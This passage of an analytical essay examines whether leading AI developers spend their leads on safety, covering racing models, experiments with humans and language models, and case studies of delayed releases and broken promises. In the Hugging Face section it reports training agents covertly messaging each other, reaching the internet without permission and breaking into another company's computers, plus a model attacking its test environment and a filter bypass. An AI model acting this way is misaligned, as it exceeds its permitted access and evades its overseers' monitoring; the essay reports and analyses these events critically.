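When the hazard is low, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants to slow down. If they also discount future profits heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome for two companies that start level on the benchmark. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. When the hazard is in between, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

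In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the benchmark, and the rival is slightly behind. If the leader expects the rival to pace after drawing level, it slows down, and both companies stay safe permanently. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down brings only a short period of safety and loses it the lead. In that case, slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but a company that cares only about profit will race. A company that also cared about the people a disaster would kill would find it easier to slow down.

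This supports part of the lead argument, since even a selfish leader may slow down. But the leader in this model gives up its whole lead in return for its rival also slowing down, rather than stopping to make its system safe and still finishing first.

If the benchmark is far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A company that plans to race now and be careful later may therefore find that pausing is no longer worthwhile. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

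A greater danger also favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas a greater catastrophe did not slow two equally careful players in Tan's. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can avoid the loss altogether by staying on the benchmark together.

A leader that is far ahead may pause even if its rival does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is well ahead, under some conditions the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard fears a catastrophe less and races to overtake it.

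A lone pause achieves little if rivals carry on. In Gan's model, which separates labs' reasons for hurrying, a lab that alone adopts the pace that would be best for all of them reduces risk less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway.

### Hidden models and slow news

Companies can't see their rivals' unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a deployment lag, during which a company's newest work is invisible to its rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A company that secretly races while the other paces gains a head start equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. With a lag of six months and *g* at 0.5, the racing company would get three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival noticed.

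Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower threshold, and it can survive any lag when the hazard is above the upper threshold. Between the two, as long as the risk never rises above the upper threshold, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. If the risk above the benchmark is constant, the longest workable lag under the table's values is about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.2 at a hazard of 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has admitted, could shorten the lag.

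At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and builds a harsher model, in which a company that stops can never start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival would risk more than it gained by going on alone. If the companies are slow to learn of a stop, both may race until a disaster happens. Even if they learn fairly quickly, each would prefer to stop second.

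The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to ever stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because a company then loses little by waiting for proof. Still faster news makes stopping possible again. A founder who says her rivals would never stop, whatever she did, is describing the low-trust case, and if her rivals say the same about her, that case applies to all of them.

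These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But their teams make a single choice after seeing only how strong their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to restraint they observe. Real companies decide how fast to go many times a year, so openness about unreleased models seems more likely to help than to hurt.

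### People playing the race

The main experiment on this question used a game developed from the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, developers can ignore safety to move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When ignoring safety makes them 50 per cent faster and the race is short, the model predicts that unsafe development will spread whenever the risk of a setback is below about 78 per cent. But once the risk is above 33 per cent, everyone would do better if they were all safe.

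Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants, and each played a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

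Only winners risked losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two groups. Choosing Unsafe so often was a poor strategy at the higher risks. In a race of average length with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose Safe would get 59 each.

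The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held up. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 of the players. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so.

The effect in the paper's title, that players who fall behind cut safety more, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, which would correspond to a drop from 56 per cent to about 49 per cent. After other combinations of choices, the effect was close to zero or reversed. In a simpler analysis without these combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers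 call the finding exploratory and warn that it does not establish cause and effect.

The experiment therefore gives the lead argument modest support at best. Some people became more careful when they were ahead, but in a later analysis of the same data, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Choosing Unsafe was how players got ahead in this game. If real races are similar, the company in front is less likely to be a careful one.

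### Language models playing the race

That later analysis is in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), in which seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same game. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The human figure was 56 per cent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Individual people also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

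In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's behaviour was consistent with the lead argument: it chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the researchers instructed it to act like an executive with a high appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. They suspect the pattern reversed because frequent Unsafe choices had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time whatever its position.

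Instructions affected the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. Changing the assigned personality from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk had predicted almost nothing about their choices.

It isn't clear how well the models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better. Even so, their choices are better evidence of how AI systems respond to a prompt than of how a company's managers would behave.

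### Companies with investors

A company's managers decide with other people's money, which the games leave out. A player in the experiment who wants to be careful can choose Safe, but a chief executive who wants to pause may have to persuade a board, and shareholders who bought in expecting fast growth may try to replace her.

The games also make keeping a lead less tempting than it would be for a real developer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gains nothing by winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real company with a large lead can charge more, hire better people and raise money on better terms. Fudenberg and Koh make a lead profitable, but a company in their model can pause for as long as it likes, keep earning from its existing technology and then return to full speed. A real developer that paused would still have to pay for its data centres,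 and some of its researchers might leave for a company still training new models.

In this model, companies that care more about distant profits are more likely to pace. A company that has to raise new money every year from impatient investors would tend to be impatient too, and so less likely to pace. But an investor who owns equal shares in two rivals could help, because she loses little when one overtakes the other. In the terms of the Armstrong model, her enmity is low.

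The experiment probably makes caution look more financially attractive to a company than it is. A setback wiped out only the winner's own earnings, so self-interested players had a strong reason to be careful, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. But nobody in the experiment was deciding about human lives, and some managers might take much more care if they were.

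Finally, both companies in the pacing model can see exactly where the safety benchmark is. In reality, researchers at the same company disagree about how dangerous its systems are. A leader might sincerely intend to pause when its models become too dangerous but never do it, because the people who judge the danger work for a company that would lose money by stopping.

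## Whether leads have been spent on caution

Since 2019, companies at or near the front have held systems back for safety several times, and at other times they have cut testing short. These cases are better evidence of what a leader will do than games or equations, because the managers had real rivals and money at stake. But a delay can look more cautious than it is. A company may put off a release that would have earned it little, or keep training its next model while it tests the current one.

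### Four tests

A delay counts as a lead spent on caution only if it does well on four questions:

1. Was there a lead? A company that is level with its rivals, or behind them, has none to spend.
2. Did the company give up something costly, such as sales, customers or months of progress?
3. Did its staff use the time for safety work?
4. What ended the delay? If the company finished the safety work, its lead was long enough. If a rival's release ended the delay, the lead ran out first.

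Whether a delay reduces a company's lead depends on what was delayed. Suppose a company is six months ahead and holds back a finished model for three months. If its researchers spend those months using the model and training the next one, customers have to wait, but the company's lead in the laboratory is still six months. It may even grow, because rivals can't learn from a model they can't use. If the company stops training for three months, its lead falls to three. Delaying a release also protects people only from what outsiders might do with the model, not from any danger it poses while its developers are training it or using it themselves.

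A company that stops after an accident may be acting responsibly, but the lead argument requires a developer to stop before one happens, since the accident could be a catastrophe.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

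OpenAI had a short lead. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. From then on, anyone could download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding.

Some of the nine months did go to safety work. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible people found the model's writing, a group at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda, and OpenAI built a tool to detect its output. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

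OpenAI gave up little by delaying the full release of GPT-2, because it was not yet selling access to its models. It also kept working on its next model, GPT-3, which followed six months after the full release.

Some academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping the model from researchers who could have studied its faults. OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication, which might matter more for later models. Both accounts are plausible. The danger now looks slight, and withholding the model gained only the time somebody else needed to train a similar one.

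### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it private. In its 2023 statement of core views, it said it had chosen to use the model for safety research and did not want to speed up progress by showing off new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and said the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed by then.

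Anthropic probably gave up a good deal by not releasing a chatbot in the summer of 2022. Given how quickly ChatGPT caught on, Anthropic might have won many of its users. It is less clear whether Anthropic had a lead. Claude may have been better than any chatbot the public could use, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, that August.

The delay ended because a rival went ahead. Defenders can say that Anthropic made a real sacrifice to avoid setting off a race, though critics can reply that the race started a few months later anyway. The wait did not make Anthropic less ambitious. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company was pitching investors a model ten times as capable as the best existing ones, and telling them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

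OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023. It said it had spent six of them making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts who looked for dangerous behaviour. By its own measurements, the finished model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

Of the early cases, this one fits the lead argument best. OpenAI was far ahead, since rivals took roughly another year to release a model as good. It gave up months of sales and used the time for safety work. Altman also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he did not present this as a sacrifice for safety, and the company may have been waiting for chips or ideas.

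But OpenAI was not cautious about everything in those months. It released ChatGPT, based on an older model, halfway through. The New York Times reported that executives had worried rivals would release chatbots first. Members of the public were also using GPT-4 five weeks before its official launch, because Microsoft had built it into the Bing chatbot.

OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on other companies to hurry. OpenAI published this prediction but launched without the extra delay. It was much less willing to use its lead to slow the race than to make its own model safer.

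### The 20 per cent promise

In July 2023, OpenAI's lead was about as long as any developer's has been since. That month it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. A company that gives up chips for safety research spends its lead almost as surely as one that waits, since it could have used the chips to train models.

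OpenAI did not keep the promise. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised fifth. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

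OpenAI also shortened its testing. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that internal and outside testers sometimes had only days to test a new model, when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

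OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process faster, which is reasonable but incomplete. A company can run ten thousand prepared questions overnight, but automation can't similarly speed up the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where someone has to work out what to look for.

OpenAI could still delay a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone would be able to download. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because nobody could take the weights back afterwards. The company released the model in early August, after a delay of weeks, and the model was never going to earn much directly.

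By 2025 Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had released models close to OpenAI's best. OpenAI had lost most of the lead that might have allowed long tests, though it had begun to cut back on safety work before its rivals caught up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be much more capable than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026), the company for the first time spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

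In testing, Anthropic's new model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without help. On a set of real flaws in Firefox, it produced a complete working attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos generally and would instead give access to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that more than 40 large technology companies took part, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic offered them $100 million in free use of the model. It gave another $4 million to open-source security projects. By June, according to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.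 These figures measure how much work the defenders had to do, not how much safer the delay made everyone, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

Anthropic said in the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It dealt with hacking separately.

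A supporter can correctly say that Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required, and a critic can correctly reply that the rules didn't cover the model's most obvious danger and that only the managers' good sense kept it off the market. The case is good evidence of how Anthropic's leaders behaved in April 2026, when they could wait without much harm to the company, and weaker evidence of what they would do if they couldn't.

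### What Anthropic held back, and for how long

Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos but kept using it internally. Its staff had the model for 15 weeks before any version reached the public, and technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, although outside estimates were much lower. The company was also developing its next generation of models for general use, along with the safeguards they would need. It judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". If Mythos sped up the work at all, Anthropic's research lead may have grown during the delay.

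The hold was still worth something, because the danger Anthropic was worried about came mostly from outsiders, and criminals can't attack a hospital with a model they can't get. But Anthropic was not slowing down the development of a dangerous technology, which the lead argument says a careful leader will do.

The delay could also last only so long, because rivals were working on similar models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that defenders had "something like six months" before models that anyone can download would be as good at finding bugs. OpenAI caught up sooner. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that both far exceeded the earlier trend in the length of hacking tasks that models could complete. They scored about the same on its expert-level tasks, at 69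 and 71 per cent. GPT-5.5 was on public sale by 12 June at the latest, so Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted no more than about two months after the announcement.

Anthropic's lead in other kinds of work was longer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored the public version of Mythos four points above the next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. OpenAI did not say it had passed Anthropic's most advanced models until September.

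That public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that it was the same underlying model with filters added. The system passed certain requests for help with hacking, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, which was too weak to help much with the most dangerous tasks. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

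When Anthropic first announced Mythos, it said it would not widen access until it had built good enough safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It then set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing that this would annoy customers.

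The company was clearly keen to sell the model too. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that it had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic charged twice as much for it as for its Opus models. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the nine weeks Anthropic needed for the filters, or whether it would have waited longer if OpenAI had not been selling GPT-5.5.

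Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of the best model in the world, though the publicity must have offset some of the lost revenue. Platformer's writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, saw a case for calling Glasswing the company's "founding thesis in action", because a safety-focused developer had encountered a dangerous ability first and was using its head start to protect others. The same article calls the premise deeply uncomfortable, because it requires someone to build the dangerous model first. It also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful ways of breaking into almost every software project people had heard of.

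### The export-control order

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government forced a delay on Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order under export-control law on the evening of 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company says it could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for all its customers.

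Researchers at Amazon had found that they could get past Fable's filters by asking it to look for flaws in software, and in one case Fable wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It said several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

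The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. By the time the order was lifted, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. So the delay produced some safety work, although Anthropic thought the fault it corrected was minor.

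Unlike Anthropic's own precautions, the order covered the company's foreign employees, so for a while part of its staff could not legally use its best models. It also delayed the company that had been more open about what its model could do, which may teach other developers to keep quiet. But the government asked OpenAI, too, to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

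A founder may plan to use her lead for caution at the right moment, but a government can make her use it at a time it chooses, over a danger she considers trivial, while her rivals keep training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed an accident that its staff had several chances to prevent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, during training, an AI agent left a note for other agents in shared software, where OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. Over the next weeks, agents used the same software to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, which many of them were not supposed to have access to. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later dealt with the consequences did not know what that team had seen.

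On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the system and let the hacking tests resume without understanding how much the agents had been cooperating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and by 12 July they had broken into several groups of computers at Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly disclosed its role two days later.

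A pause of a few days in late May or early July, to find out why agents were passing notes, might have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed the signs and failed to act on them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

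The company readily described the incident afterwards as a "warning shot", but it would have been more reassuring if it had also treated the notes in May as a warning.

### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the paper was published on 18 August.

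On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risk, had included such a level since 2023. Roughly, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

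The pause was partly caution that OpenAI had planned years earlier and partly a reaction to an accident. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it has also written that it paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its systems, and the break-in came weeks before it had its results on Astra. The framework alone might have led to some pause in August, but without the break-in, OpenAI would have had much less reason to stop training that didn't involve Astra or to rebuild the systems it trained everything on.

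OpenAI did use the time for safety work. It isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other. It also set automated detectors to watch the internal activity of models during training and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. Staff must now stop a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Unlike a two-week pause, this overhead recurs with every run, so it slows the company somewhat for as long as the monitoring lasts.

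OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays" but did not say how large they were. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so the lost weeks presumably mattered much more.

It is doubtful whether OpenAI had a lead to spend. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as "striving to regain the initiative", and Anthropic's models had led the public rankings in June. OpenAI may have believed that Astra put it ahead in private. If it did not, it stopped part of its most important work while behind, which weakens the claim that only a leader can be cautious. However, the pause was short, and OpenAI's other research and product work continued.

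### When the run resumed

OpenAI ended the hold on the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Nolan's report that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model that day probably refers to this restart. Even if the hold began as soon as OpenAI discovered the break-in, it lasted less than six weeks.

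OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead, and it published some. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests when OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but OpenAI designed the test after the accident to catch the behaviour it had just seen, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the incident on 26 August, but OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

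On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for approved testers. The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI first warned that the model might be critically dangerous. Anthropic had kept the public waiting nine weeks for Mythos, though OpenAI could build on safeguards it had developed for earlier models. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't measure the delay because the company had never announced a release date.

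Anthropic's rivals did not wait for it. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic may have made a sacrifice of its own in development, since Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next big pretraining run. Such a delay would matter more to the lead argument than holding Mythos back did, but it is hard to assess on the word of one former employee, however well placed.

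OpenAI presented its pause as proof that it was pacing its models' development. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously slowed one of its own models because of hacking risks. But in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", and that governments should stop companies from building superhuman autonomous systems at all.

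Aguirre is right that a pause of this length could not change the industry's direction. It is still the best-documented case of a frontier developer stopping training for safety, and the developer did real work during the pause. But the developer stopped only after its systems had attacked another company, and it resumed when it was satisfied with its own repairs. No developer with a clear lead is yet known to have halted training of its most capable model before an accident and waited to resume until outsiders agreed that it was safe.

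### The cases compared

| Case | Was there a lead? | What did the company give up? | Did the time go to safety work? | What ended the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, release (2019) | Yes, about six months | Very little | Some of it | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse; others had copied the model |
| Claude, release (2022–23) | Unclear | Probably an early start in the chatbot market | Yes | Rivals' public systems caught up |
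| GPT-4, release (2022–23) | Yes, about a year | Months of sales | Yes | OpenAI was satisfied; Bing users had the model earlier |
| OpenAI's 20 per cent promise and shorter tests (2023–25) | Yes at first, then shrinking | Much less than it promised | Less than staff wanted | There was no delay to end |
| Mythos Preview, release (2026) | Yes, but two months or less in hacking | Nine weeks of general sales | Yes | Anthropic judged its filters good enough |
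| Fable 5, access (June 2026) | Yes | 18 days of sales, by government order | A new filter | The government lifted the order |
| OpenAI's largest run, training (2026) | Doubtful | Less than six weeks, plus continuing monitoring costs | Yes, after an accident | OpenAI judged that it had met its own new rules |

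## Whether promises to spend a lead can bind

Anyone who supports a company because of the lead argument is relying on a promise. A lead makes people safer only if the company that holds it later gives it up, and the company will have to do that when it has the most to lose by stopping.

Suppose breaking a public promise would cost a company $2 billion, because some of its staff would leave and some customers would trust it less. While the company is small, a three-month pause costs it $500 million in lost sales, so it keeps its word. A few years later the same pause would cost $10 billion, and it breaks its word. Outsiders could have learned from its earlier record only that it kept promises when keeping them cost less than breaking them.

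Companies are also wary of making an unconditional promise to stop, since a careless rival could then overtake them. So they attach conditions, and the value of the promise depends on who decides whether those conditions are met.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

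OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when, according to press reports, the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, with Amodei as chief executive. Amodei declined, and there is no public sign that the Charter played a part in the proposal.

By 2026 the Charter's condition for helping a rival was no longer far-fetched. Anthropic's models led the public rankings in June, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". If AGI was that close, OpenAI's board could reasonably have asked whether Anthropic was the kind of project the Charter's drafters had in mind. OpenAI's managers could have answered that OpenAI was just as close, or that Anthropic had the wrong values. A company that races because it distrusts its rivals will seldom decide that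 one of them is safe enough to help. Seven months before the Charter came out, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis.

### What Anthropic's early backers heard

Anthropic reportedly assured its early backers in private that it would not push the frontier, but the evidence is mostly people's recollections. The dispute over these assurances became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on common tests. The writer Gwern Branwen reported on LessWrong that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that the company would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier.

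Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that he had kept hearing the same claim before he joined. When he asked the company's staff, they described a looser policy of avoiding unnecessary acceleration and releasing models when the benefits outweighed the downsides. He concluded that people who remembered a firm commitment had misunderstood.

Anthropic's public statements from 2023 fit his account a little better. The company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities, which is a statement of intent, not a pledge. But that spring it pitched investors on a far stronger model than any on the market, which gave some backers reason to expect it to push ahead. If Moskovitz, an experienced investor, did come away with the wrong idea, Anthropic's leaders were either unclear or content to leave the matter vague. An unwritten assurance can't bind a company, because the parties will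 later disagree about what it was.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic put its next promise in writing in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if a model became capable enough to need the next level of safeguards before they were ready, it would pause training or hold back the release until they were. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

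The policy always had an exception, which grew over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the change. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it would then press the US government to act. Anthropic had been founded to deal with less careful rivals, so the exception now covered a likely case.

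The promise did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its models were dangerous enough to need them. But eight days earlier it had revised the policy to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that this level had to withstand, arguing that its models did not warrant such protection. The change may have been right, but it shows how easily a company can amend a rule that it wrote, interprets and will soon have to meet.

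### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave up the one-sided pause in version 3 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

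Anthropic also blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan was blunter about rivals, telling TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

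Williams and Freund add a reason related to honesty. Under the old policy, a company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold might have had to stop, so it had an incentive not to admit it.

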